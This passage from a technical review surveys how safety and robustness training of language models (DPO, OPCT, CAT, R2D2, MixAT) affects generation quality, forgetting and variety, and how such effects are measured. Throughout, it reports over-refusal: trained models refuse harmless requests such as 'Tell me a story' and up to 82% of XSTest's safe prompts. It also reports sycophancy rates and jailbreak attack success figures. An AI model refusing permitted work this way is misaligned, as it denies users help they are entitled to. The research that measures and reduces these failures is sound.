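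With Mistral 7B, MaPPO achieved a win rate of 30.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 18.2% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts, the win rates were 18.4% for MaPPO and 14.2% for DPO. These comparisons are with plain DPO, so they don't show whether a likelihood term would have done as well as MaPPO.

Mao and colleagues go further with their bidirectional negative feedback (BNF) loss, which needs no pairs at all. It treats each response separately, as preferred or rejected, and weakens the push on a token whenever the token's probability moves away from its original value. For a token with current probability $p$ and original probability $q$, the strength of the push on its logit, before averaging over the response, is

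$$\begin{cases} 1-p & \text{if } p \ge q \\ p\,(1-q)/q & \text{if } p < q \end{cases}$$

BNF pushes down a rejected token that starts at probability 0.30 with a strength of 0.70. Once the probability has fallen to 0.03, the strength is only 0.07, whereas a plain away loss would have increased it to 0.97. BNF is therefore good at avoiding a collapse, but the same formula makes it weak at reversing one. If a preferred token drops from 0.30 to 0.03 as a side effect of other updates, BNF pulls it back with a strength of 0.07, while ordinary cross-entropy would pull with 0.97.

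Mao and colleagues compared BNF with several existing losses, two of which include cross-entropy on the preferred response. SLiC-HF adds it to a loss that falls to zero once the preferred response is more likely than the rejected one by a set margin, and ORPO adds it to a loss on the ratio of the two responses' odds. The table shows the length-corrected win rate on Arena-Hard and the average score on four tests of mathematics, code and general knowledge.

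| Training | Llama 3 8B: Arena-Hard | Llama 3 8B: four tests | Mistral 7B: Arena-Hard | Mistral 7B: four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9 | 46.5 | 19.2 | 31.2 |
| DPO | 60.4 | 41.8 | 29.8 | 30.2 |
| SLiC-HF | 49.1 | 42.6 | 28.9 | 30.7 |
| ORPO | 49.6 | 45.5 | 33.4 | 28.8 |
| BNF | 54.8 | 45.8 | 35.2 | 30.4 |

BNF gave better chat answers than SLiC-HF and ORPO, the two losses with a likelihood term, and on most comparisons its loss in reasoning was similar or smaller. On Llama 3, DPO had by far the highest chat score but lost the most on the other tests, while ORPO kept nearly all of the original ability but gained much less in chat. The Llama 3 results fit the complaint that likelihood terms protect reasoning but weaken chat, but on Mistral ORPO did better than DPO in chat and worse in reasoning. SLiC-HF and ORPO also differ from DPO in the preference loss itself, so a direct test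 would train the same model with BNF and with DPO plus a likelihood term. Mao and colleagues did not include DPO plus a likelihood term in their main comparison.

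## Experiments on who writes the target outputs

SecPO, which trains on the original model's own answers, preserved quality better than CAT, which trains on UltraChat conversations. The two methods also differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't show that the source of the targets made the difference. Other experiments vary the source more directly, taking targets from an older model, a larger model, the model before training, or the current model at each training step.

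### Old targets and fresh ones

Irpan and colleagues trained models against sycophancy with cross-entropy on two sets of answers. The fresh set was each model's own answers to the clean questions, as in BCT. The old set came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older and weaker model. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Avoids sycophancy: before | Old targets | Fresh targets | MMLU: before | Old targets | Fresh targets |
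|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.8 | 61.7 | 61.0 | 52.8 | 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 70.3 | 80.0 | 76.9 | 77.3 | 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 64.0 | 74.0 | 65.9 | 65.3 | 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 73.0 | 79.5 | 81.4 | 79.7 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 81.4 | 89.2 | 90.3 | 66.4 | 89.1 |

Fresh targets gave higher MMLU accuracy in all five models and less sycophancy in four, with a tie in the fifth. Gemini lost 24 points on MMLU when it trained on the old answers, and it also became more sycophantic. Cross-entropy may have pulled it down towards the level of a weaker author. But the other large drop was in Gemma 2 2B, the weakest of the five, and the three models in between hardly changed, so a mismatch in style or answer format may matter too.

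For jailbreaks, the old refusals came from the previous generation of the same family: Gemma 2 for Gemma 3, and Gemini 2.0 Flash for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In averages over two tests each, Gemma 3 27B answered 76.6% of harmless prompts after training on old refusals and 91.2% after training on fresh ones, and attacks succeeded 11.8% and 14.7% of the time. Gemma 3 4B showed the same pattern. Gemini showed the reverse, answering 85.1% of harmless prompts with old refusals and 75.5% with fresh ones, while attacks succeeded 12.6% and 5.7% of the time. In each model, the version that stopped more attacks also refused more harmless prompts, so the two sets of targets may just have left the models at different points on the same trade-off.

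Irpan and colleagues suggest that responses from the previous generation of models were not outdated enough to do harm, whereas those from GPT-3.5 Turbo were. They add that whether older responses do harm may depend on the measure. After jailbreak training, MMLU accuracy was 0.5 to 1.6 points lower with old refusals than with fresh ones in all three models. Gemini's score also fell with fresh refusals, from 90.3% before any training to 85.4% after. They leave open whether staleness is about benchmark ability, style or something else. They also count responses by human experts as stale data, but they tested only responses by other models.

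### On-policy consistency training

Fresh targets still come from a model that no longer exists once training has begun. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, replace them with text that the model writes during training. Their method, OPCT, starts with two identical copies of a model. One copy, the student, reads the altered prompt $\tilde{x}$ and writes an answer $y$. The other copy stays frozen and writes nothing. It reads the clean prompt $x$ and scores the student's answer token by token:

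$$\delta_t = \log p(y_t \mid \tilde{x}, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The sum of these differences, averaged over the student's own answers, is the reverse KL divergence from the frozen copy, and training lowers it. Suppose the user adds "THE ANSWER IS C" to a multiple-choice question. If the student writes "C" with probability 0.6, and the frozen copy, whose prompt lacks the hint, gives it 0.06, the difference in log-probability is 2.30 and the update makes "C" less likely. If the student instead writes "D", with probability 0.3 under the student and 0.9 under the frozen copy, the difference is −1.10 and the update makes "D" more likely.

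The comparison method was BCT, which uses the frozen copy's answers as fixed targets. Han and colleagues ran both methods on three problems. For sycophancy, they trained on 14,222 prompt pairs made from 4,998 questions and tested on 6,000 pairs made from other questions. For jailbreaks, they trained on 100 harmful requests, each rewritten as a role-play or similar scenario, and tested on 100 others. The third problem was safety awareness. The frozen copy gets an extra fact in its instructions, such as that children under two should not eat whole cherry tomatoes, and the student must learn to mention it unprompted.

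The sycophancy experiments covered Qwen3-8B, Nemotron-30B and gpt-oss-20b. On average, the models picked the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after cross-entropy on fixed answers and 8.1% after OPCT. OPCT gave the lowest rate for each model.

Both methods stopped nearly all of a fixed set of jailbreak attacks. Han and colleagues then trained a separate attacker model against each defended model and gave it 40 attempts per request. The attacker succeeded on at most 1.2% of requests after OPCT. After cross-entropy training, according to the paper's table, it succeeded on 16.9% of requests for Qwen3-4B, 12.0% for Qwen3-8B and none for gpt-oss-20b. The paper's text gives lower figures for the two Qwen models, but the order is the same.

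The methods differed more in how well they preserved the models' capabilities. After sycophancy training with cross-entropy, gpt-oss-20b lost between 15 and 35 points on each of three tests: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), IFEval and MATH-500 (competition mathematics). With OPCT, it stayed within about 7 points of its original scores. The next table shows the percentages after jailbreak training.

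| Model | Training | GPQA-Diamond | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 40.9 | 89.2 | 84.3 |
| | Cross-entropy | 39.4 | 87.6 | 45.3 |
| | OPCT | 43.4 | 88.6 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 57.1 | 80.8 | 84.1 |
| | Cross-entropy | 16.7 | 57.4 | 76.9 |
| | OPCT | 37.9 | 59.2 | 76.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 62.6 | 90.6 | 74.1 |
| | Cross-entropy | 3.5 | 6.8 | 10.2 |
| | OPCT | 57.6 | 88.4 | 62.1 |

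Cross-entropy training reduced gpt-oss-20b to single-digit accuracy in science and mathematics and to about 10% on IFEval. OPCT avoided this collapse, but "minimal capability degradation" understates the other losses in the table. Under OPCT, Qwen3-8B lost about 20 points in both science and mathematics, and all three models lost 8 to 16 points on IFEval. Training a model on text it wrote itself was not enough to preserve its abilities.

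OPCT is also much slower, because the student must generate new answers at every step. Three sycophancy runs took about 48 hours in total, while six cross-entropy runs took about 2.5 hours, including the time to generate the targets. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their three capability tests, which measure knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, leave out code, long documents and the quality of conversation. The results therefore give little evidence about whether the models' prose got worse.

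### Why did self-written targets fail?

The collapse of gpt-oss-20b is puzzling, because a likelihood term on the original model's outputs should keep a model close to its original behaviour. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing at random would score about 25%. The model's score of 3.5% means that it mostly gave no valid answer. It may have refused, stopped early or written something the scoring program could not parse. Han and colleagues report much more over-refusal in this model after cross-entropy training, which is consistent with refusals, since every jailbreak target was a refusal and the training included no utility data.

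Training settings could explain much of the jailbreak result. The cross-entropy runs used ten times the learning rate of the OPCT runs. They also made repeated passes over the same 100 or so refusals. For gpt-oss-20b, cross-entropy made nine passes and OPCT made five. In the safety-awareness experiments, Qwen3-4B also trained with cross-entropy on answers from its frozen copy, but these were helpful answers, the learning rate was a fifth as high, and training made a single pass. All three capability scores stayed within the margin of error of their original levels, whereas the same model lost 39 points on IFEval after jailbreak training. Both runs used self-written targets, so those can't be the whole cause of the loss.

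The sycophancy result is harder to attribute to tuning, because those runs made one pass at the lower learning rate and gpt-oss-20b still lost 15 to 35 points. The format of the reasoning is a more likely cause. This model writes its reasoning and its final answer in two separate channels. When it reached the length limit before answering, the data program recorded the whole text as the answer and left the reasoning empty. Training on such examples taught the model to skip reasoning, and an early version collapsed. Han and colleagues removed the faulty examples, which left 12,266 of the 14,222 pairs, and the reported losses were measured after this repair. But the repair also discarded the questions on which the model reasoned longest, so the remaining targets lean towards short reasoning, which may hurt performance most on hard science and mathematics.

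*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* reports similar problems with targets that the model has rewritten itself. Sometimes the model reasons endlessly, and sometimes it comments on its instructions instead of following them. The method drops targets longer than 5,000 tokens and targets with phrases typical of such commentary, because a model trained on the commentary might learn to discuss its task instead of doing it.

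There is also reason to expect some damage even with clean data and careful tuning. For sycophancy, the frozen copy wrote one answer per question by always taking its most likely token, and training reused that answer for every version of the hint, so each answer was used nearly three times on average. Such an answer is not a representative sample of how the model writes, but cross-entropy pushes all its tokens towards probability 1, even in the large majority of pairs where the hint had not swayed the model. Under OPCT, if the student already answers like the frozen copy, the differences between them are near zero and training changes almost nothing.

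OPCT and the comparison method differ in the source of the text, the direction of the KL divergence, the learning rate and the number of passes, so the experiment cannot show which difference matters most. Training with cross-entropy on several sampled answers per question, rewritten before each pass, would have separated the effects of some of these differences.

Fixed targets written by the model itself have also worked. *ThinkSafe* (2026) prompts a frozen copy of a reasoning model to refuse harmful requests and explain why, filters the results with a safety classifier, and fine-tunes the model on what remains. Safety improved substantially in the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families, while reasoning stayed competitive. On the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, the method came close to an on-policy method in both safety and reasoning and took far less time. Its targets contain reasoning as well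 as a refusal, which again suggests that the format of the targets matters. According to the paper, however, a fixed dataset matches the model's own writing less closely as training goes on.

### Forgetting under supervised and on-policy training

*Retaining by Doing* studies that drift. Chen and colleagues trained four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on one of three tasks: following instructions, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles. They then measured the average drop in accuracy on the other tasks, mathematics and two safety tests. They trained one version of each model with cross-entropy on correct answers written by Llama 3.3 70B, another with cross-entropy on correct answers the model itself had written before training, and a third with reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps writing new answers and gets a reward for correct ones.

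Both kinds of cross-entropy training caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning. On instruction following, training on the larger model's answers improved the model more than reinforcement learning did, but it also caused more forgetting than training on self-written answers. Having the model write its own targets therefore helped, but not enough. Forgetting fell substantially when the model wrote a new set of answers at the start of each pass. This takes much less compute than writing new text at every step, and the result suggests that a likelihood term's targets need refreshing only occasionally.

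At a tenth of the usual learning rate, training on self-written answers caused less forgetting, but the models never reached the same accuracy on the new task, even after ten passes through the data instead of two. Chen and colleagues also tested whether the penalty for diverging from the original model explains the advantage of reinforcement learning. Removing the penalty made little difference, except for the Llama models on instruction following.

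Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, reached a similar result and investigated its cause. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, dozens of times with different settings, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning barely changed the old abilities, while cross-entropy training weakened them as it improved performance on the new task. The best predictor of forgetting was $\text{KL}(p_{\text{ref}} \,\Vert\, p)$, measured only on prompts from the new task. It explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-recognition network, where they could measure the divergence precisely.

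Cross-entropy is the sum of entropy and forward KL, so a likelihood term lowers this same forward KL when the original model writes the targets. The finding therefore gives some support for that kind of term. But it is a correlation, and lowering the KL directly may not protect a model as well as the correlation suggests.

The image experiment also tested whether on-policy training itself reduces forgetting. The network had to say whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct. Suppose that, for an even digit, the original network gives 0.6 to "4", 0.2 to "2" and 0.2 to odd digits. The closest distribution that is always correct gives 0.75 to "4" and 0.25 to "2". Cross-entropy on labels chosen this way caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, while cross-entropy on arbitrary correct labels caused more. Training a fresh network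 on the outputs of one trained with reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off as reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that forgetting depends on the distribution a model learns, not on the algorithm.

This is hard to reconcile with *Retaining by Doing*. If a model samples answers and keeps only the correct ones, the kept answers are a sample from exactly that closest distribution, as *ThinkSafe* also argues for its filtered refusals. Self-written targets should then beat reinforcement learning, but they did worse in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The most likely explanation is the amount of data. The image network learned from the full distribution over ten labels, but a language model is trained on only a few of the many good answers to each prompt, and cross-entropy treats every other answer as wrong. That would also explain why drawing new samples before each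 pass helps.

The theory behind the on-policy advantage is less settled than the experiments. Reverse KL did better in Chen and colleagues' simulation with two bell curves, but forward KL kept slightly more of the old behaviour when the model had only one. They argue that language models are more like the two-curve case because they can do many different things.

### Loss of variety

If cross-entropy treats every unseen answer as wrong, it should also narrow the range of answers a model writes. In Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of two teacher models removed most of the variety. Li and colleagues found a much milder effect when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a dataset with answers by GPT-4, several Llama 2 models and others. They sampled 32 answers to each of 100 questions and scored how little the answers overlapped in wording, from 0 to 100. The pretrained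 model scored 73.6 and the fine-tuned one 71.1. The two studies used different measures and models, and Li and colleagues gave the pretrained model five worked examples in its prompt, which probably already narrowed its answers. Still, a dataset with answers from many sources might well preserve more variety than one with answers from two, though neither study tested this.

Their alternative loss, GEM, scored 75.4. Li and colleagues used a softer version than the one that takes probability only from the most likely wrong token. It lowers each wrong token's logit in proportion to $p_j^{1/\beta}$, where $p_j$ is the token's probability and $\beta$ is 0.7, so it lowers unlikely tokens' logits less than cross-entropy does. GEM also has a different optimum from cross-entropy, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the targets. If 90% of the targets continue "I like" with "coffee"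 and 10% with "tea", the optimum is 0.9 and 0.1 under cross-entropy but about 0.82 and 0.18 under GEM.

The extra variety helped when the models had many attempts at a programming problem. With a single attempt, the cross-entropy model solved 32.7% of problems and the GEM model solved 32.6%. With 100 attempts, at least one was right for 75.5% of problems with cross-entropy and 82.5% with GEM. GEM also reduced forgetting, though the reduction was modest in absolute terms. Average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by 0.3 points with GEM and by 1.5 with cross-entropy.

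A simpler idea is to keep the cross-entropy and add a bonus for entropy, so that the model earns something for spreading its probability. Li and colleagues tried this and got nonsense. One answer about Atlantis, otherwise fluent, contained fragments of foreign words and a stray piece of computer code. The reason is visible in the push on a wrong token's logit. With a bonus of weight $\gamma$ and an entropy of $H$ at that position, it is

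$$p_j\left[\gamma\,(-\log p_j - H) - 1\right]$$

The −1 comes from the cross-entropy and the rest from the bonus. At a weight of 0.1, which worked best in their tests, and an entropy of 0.4, the total is positive for every token with a probability below about 0.00003. The bonus therefore doesn't raise the probability of "tea", a plausible word, but does raise the probability of thousands of tokens that make no sense. A thousand of them at a probability of 0.00003 add up to a 3% chance of nonsense at each position.

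Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Entropy Regularization*, argue for the opposite change, a penalty on entropy. They consider tasks where a program can check the answer and the training data show only one of several correct solutions. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability the model gives to the solution shown, not on how the rest is distributed. For example, a question might have two correct answers and one wrong one. A sound model gives each correct answer 0.5. Another model has memorised which correct answer appeared in training, and gives it 0.625, the other correct one 0.125 and the wrong one 0.25. The second model has the lower cross-entropy, 0.47 against 0.69, although it is wrong a quarter of the time. It also has the higher entropy, so adding an entropy penalty with a weight above about 1.1 gives the first model the lower total loss.

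In the experiments, the penalty raised accuracy on GSM8K from 49.1% to 58.2% in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, and on the harder MATH problems from 42.0% to 47.2% in one with 7 billion. On short programming tasks, accuracy rose from 52.7% to 57.1% and then fell as the penalty grew.

These results conflict less directly with Li and colleagues' findings than they appear to, because Dhanakshirur and colleagues score only one answer per problem, which would not reveal a loss of variety. But GEM, which keeps entropy higher, also improved single answers in Li and colleagues' experiments, raising GSM8K accuracy from 49.7% to 51.3%. The two papers used different models and training data, and neither tested the other's loss. GEM is more relevant to everyday writing, where many answers are acceptable and no program can check them, but neither paper combined its loss with a robustness loss.

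## Audits of how generation quality is measured

The choice of test affects whether robustness training appears to have preserved a model's quality. In some cases, the same model looks undamaged on one test and nearly unusable on another.

### The chat template

A chat template is the fixed text that a program puts around each message, including markers for where the user's turn begins and ends. Chat systems always use one, but the standard versions of MMLU and ARC leave it out. Xhonneux and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that researchers had been testing the safety of adversarially trained models with the template and their usefulness without it. A model that has learned to refuse in conversation may refuse almost nothing without the template, so these usefulness tests can miss how often it would refuse harmless requests in a real system.

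Without the template, R2D2 scored 61.7 on MMLU, slightly above Zephyr's 60.3. Xhonneux and colleagues gave R2D2 another 40 harmless requests with the template on, such as "Tell me a story" and "Explain how to bake a chocolate cake", and checked the replies by hand. R2D2 answered 42.5% of them. It also refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions with the template on, while Zephyr refused none. Going by R2D2's public code, 224 of the 256 examples in each training batch were ordinary conversations, so a large share of utility data did not prevent these refusals.

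Phi-3-mini answered 97.5% of the 40 harmless requests before training, 65% after CAT and 90% after CAPO, although CAPO uses no ordinary conversations. The other CAT models answered at least 95%. But a model that answered nearly all of these requests could still refuse many MMLU questions. After CAT, Zephyr refused hardly any of the requests but 217 MMLU questions, while Phi-3-mini refused 14 requests and only 20 MMLU questions.

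The template can even change whether training seems to have helped or harmed a model. In *MIXAT*, Dékány and colleagues ran MMLU with and without the template. R2D2 scored 0.1 points below Zephyr without the template and 7.8 points below with it. After CAT, Llama 3 8B scored 2.9 points below the original model without the template and 2.3 points above it with the template.

### Refusals that follow the wording of a request

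R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" Xhonneux and colleagues attribute this to the harmful training prompts, which are mostly commands such as "Give instructions". If few of the ordinary conversations in the training data contain such commands, refusing commands lowers the training loss almost as much as recognising harm does. The problem may not show up in MT-Bench scores even when the template is used, because MT-Bench questions have a different style.

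R2D2 also refused a request for bomb-making instructions when it was phrased as a command but answered it when it was phrased as a polite question. In a larger test with politely reworded harmful requests, however, R2D2 gave harmful responses only 12.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for Zephyr. R2D2 had evidently learned to do more than refuse requests phrased as commands, although these rates may be too low because the automatic classifier missed some harmful answers.

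Language models pick up such shortcuts in other settings too. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that models learn to associate sentence structure with a subject area, sometimes strongly enough to override the prompt's meaning.

Xue and colleagues tested how often models refuse harmless prompts that keep the harmless parts of harmful training prompts. For example, they turned a prompt about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents into one about opening the cabinet legally. After safety training that included ordinary instructions, a Llama 3 model refused 71% of these harmless prompts. Refusals fell to 45% as the prompts were reworded to be less and less like the originals.

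They also compared two sets of utility data. The model refused 95.75% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K when the set was about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca, and 0.99% when it was 248 harmless prompts modelled on the harmful ones. The smaller set weakened the defence somewhat, raising the success rate on one set of harmful requests from 1.4% to 8.0%. A likelihood term on ordinary text may therefore do little against over-refusal unless some of its prompts resemble the harmful ones.

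### What each measure detects

The table compares common measures with the four kinds of damage.

| Measure | Broken or repetitive text | Lost knowledge or reasoning | Reduced variety | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy | No | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Perplexity on reference text | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Repetition within a response | Loops only | No | No | No |
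| Diversity across responses | No | No | Yes | Only if refusals are alike |
| Judged conversation score | Yes | Partly | No | Only if the prompts provoke it |
| Length-corrected win rate | Yes | Partly | No | Only if the prompts provoke it |
| Over-refusal set | No | No | No | Yes |

Many multiple-choice tests compare the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers without having it write anything, so a model that would loop or refuse in conversation can still get full marks. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, asked two models the same questions about hazardous knowledge with and without answer options. Llama 3.1 8B almost never refused the multiple-choice form of questions it had refused in most of ten open-ended attempts, and it answered them correctly about as often as the rest. The instruction to reply with a letter was enough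 to make a refusal much less likely. Benchmarks that consist mostly of such questions are therefore a poor guide to over-refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), which studies how to reduce false refusals, varied the refusal text used in training and found negligible differences on six standard benchmarks.

Repetition measures count repeated phrases within one response, while diversity measures compare several responses to the same prompt. Self-BLEU, a diversity measure, scores how much the wording of each response overlaps with the others. Nonsense can score very well on it because random words rarely overlap. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) therefore also had a judge model rate the quality of the text. Variety in wording is also an imperfect measure of variety in meaning, as the Olmo 3 results showed.

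Judged scores such as MT-Bench come closest to what a user would notice, but an average score doesn't show why it fell. If a judge gives every refusal 1 out of 10, a model that averages 7.3 would lose a point by refusing 16% of the prompts, even if its other answers were as good as before. It would also lose a point if every answer became slightly worse.

A model's win rate depends on which model it is compared with. Fu and Wang had Llama 3 70B compare each model's answers with those of Davinci003, an old OpenAI model, and corrected for length so that a model could not win just by writing more. A win rate of 50% means equal quality. All six of their models scored above 50% before CAT, and four scored below 50% after it. A comparison with such a weak opponent may miss small losses in a strong model, because the strong model's answers can get worse and still win.

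Over-refusal sets contain harmless prompts that look harmful, and the same model can have very different refusal rates on different sets. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) found that Llama 3 8B refused 5.2% of the safe prompts in XSTest, 25.3% of those in OKTest and 67.2% of those in OR-Bench. Gemma 2 9B refused 17.6%, 27.3% and 78.7%, respectively. A low refusal rate on XSTest alone is therefore weak evidence that a model rarely refuses harmless prompts.

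Many studies count refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", which doesn't assess the rest of the reply. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes fine-tuned models that open with a refusal and then comply, go off topic or ignore the required format. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), models trained with DPO accurately refused harmful requests in Hausa, but a judge model rated 94–95% of their responses to such requests as low in quality. The untuned model was rated about as poorly, so DPO may have failed to improve the writing rather than damaged it.

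*SEDATE* (2026) supplemented its automatic safety scores with human ratings of coherence. In 66% of 70 comparisons across seven languages, people found its responses at least as coherent as those of the best competing method. The paper concludes that the safety gains did not reduce fluency, but showing this would require a comparison with the original model, and people found the competing method more coherent in the other 34% of comparisons.

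### Low perplexity and bad writing

Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss. The answer "It is Paris" has a loss of 0.77 and so a perplexity of 2.2, which means that on average the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens. Researchers usually measure perplexity on existing text, such as Wikipedia articles. As in teacher forcing, the model then never has to continue from its own mistakes.

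Suppose a damaged model has a 1% chance of repeating each sentence it writes, and once it has repeated a sentence, a 95% chance of repeating it again. About 39% of its 50-sentence answers would fall into a loop, and a loop would last 20 repetitions on average if nothing cut it short. Ordinary reference text hardly ever repeats a sentence, so the 95% chance of continuing a loop has almost no effect on perplexity. The 1% chance of starting one slightly lowers the probability of the correct token at the start of each sentence, which adds only 0.0005 to the cross-entropy with 20 tokens to a sentence.

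Perplexity also doesn't reflect how tokens are chosen during generation, even though always choosing the most likely token can produce much more repetitive text than sampling. Perplexity on encyclopedia articles can't detect over-refusal because the articles contain no requests to refuse. If the reference text resembles the target outputs in a cross-entropy term, training lowers perplexity directly, so a low score may show only that the model learned its training objective.

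*The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that models fine-tuned in different languages for one pass over the data had similar perplexity on Wikipedia text, even though the effects on safety differed. After five passes, many models complied with no harmful requests. The paper attributes this to a collapse in their capabilities, which would look like a success if only safety were measured.

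### Separating usefulness from refusal

Dékány and colleagues tested several defences on multiple-choice questions, conversation, the 40 harmless requests and the 250 safe prompts in XSTest. The table gives MMLU accuracy without the template and the percentage of harmless prompts each model answered.

| Model | Training | MMLU | 40 harmless requests | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | None | 56.2 | 100 | 98.8 |
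| | R2D2 | 56.1 | 30 | 33.6 |
| | CAT | 54.5 | 95 | 50.0 |
| | LAT, cross-entropy | 22.9 | 45 | 38.4 |
| | LAT, KL | 55.4 | 95 | 93.2 |
| | MixAT | 55.8 | 97.5 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 60.8 | 100 | 98.0 |
| | CAT | 58.0 | 65 | 48.4 |
| | LAT, KL | 55.9 | 97.5 | 84.4 |
| | MixAT | 59.1 | 85 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | None | 77.7 | 100 | 99.2 |
| | CAT | 76.5 | 92.5 | 52.4 |
| | LAT, KL | 72.7 | 95 | 78.8 |
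| | MixAT | 75.6 | 90 | 40.4 |

Apart from LAT with cross-entropy, no method lowered MMLU by more than 5 points, yet XSTest compliance fell by up to 65 points. Llama 3 kept more of its MMLU accuracy after MixAT than after LAT with a KL penalty, but it answered fewer than half as many XSTest prompts. The simple harmless requests showed little of this drop in compliance. After MixAT, Qwen answered 90% of them but only 40.4% of XSTest prompts.

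In all three models, LAT with a KL penalty caused the least over-refusal. The Zephyr model trained this way answered far more XSTest prompts than the one trained using LAT with cross-entropy, but it was much easier to attack.

Small differences on XSTest may be due to chance. When Dékány and colleagues trained Zephyr with MixAT three times, changing only the random seed, the resulting models answered 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8% of the prompts. Average multiple-choice accuracy stayed between 63.8% and 64.4%, and the MT-Bench score between 5.30 and 5.45.

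*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* also reports usefulness and over-refusal separately. After CAT, Llama 3 8B's average accuracy on six tests rose from 61.2% to 62.1%, but its MT-Bench score fell from 6.4 to 5.3 and its XSTest compliance fell from 98% to 18%. After Gemma 2 9B was trained on examples that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, its accuracy fell from 67.5% to 51.4%, but its MT-Bench score and its compliance with harmless prompts did not change.

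The paper also varied the weight of its own retention term on Gemma 2 2B. The term is a forward KL penalty on answers the original model wrote to harmless prompts, so it closely resembles a likelihood term on those answers. Raising the weight from 0 to 2 increased average compliance on XSTest and Alpaca from 40.8% to 94.5%, which is direct evidence that such a term can prevent over-refusal. Attack success rose from 0.1% to 1.8%. Accuracy rose only from 60.0% to 60.5%, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed nearly all of the benefit.

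Part of that gain may come from training on prompts similar to those in the test, since the retention data included 200 XSTest prompts and the paper tested on the other 50. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) has a similar overlap, so it treats XSTest as familiar material and also tests on four other over-refusal sets.

### A minimal test set

To support a claim of preserved generation, researchers would need to test the original and the trained model with the chat template on, using at least the following:

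1. Several hundred everyday requests, with a judge model comparing the two models' answers and correcting for length. Preserved quality should give a win rate near 50%, and with 1,000 requests the margin of error is about 3 points. People should also read a sample, since a judge model can have biases of its own.
2. Mathematics or science problems that the model must solve in writing. The scoring should separate wrong answers from refusals and unreadable replies, because accuracy alone cannot tell lost knowledge from a refusal to answer.
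3. Several responses to each of a set of prompts with many good answers, such as requests for stories. Comparing their wording, meaning and quality would reveal a loss of variety without rewarding nonsense.
4. An over-refusal set that played no part in training, plus harmless prompts that imitate the harmful training prompts, phrased both as commands and as polite questions. This checks whether the model responds to harm or to wording. Forty prompts are too few, because a model that answers all of them could still have a true refusal rate of 7%.
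5. Attacks on the same trained model with the same template and sampling settings, including a check that its refusals are coherent. Otherwise a model could seem robust in one setting and useful in another, or seem safe only because it no longer writes sense.
6. At least three training runs with different random seeds, since XSTest compliance varied by 26 points between otherwise identical runs of MixAT.
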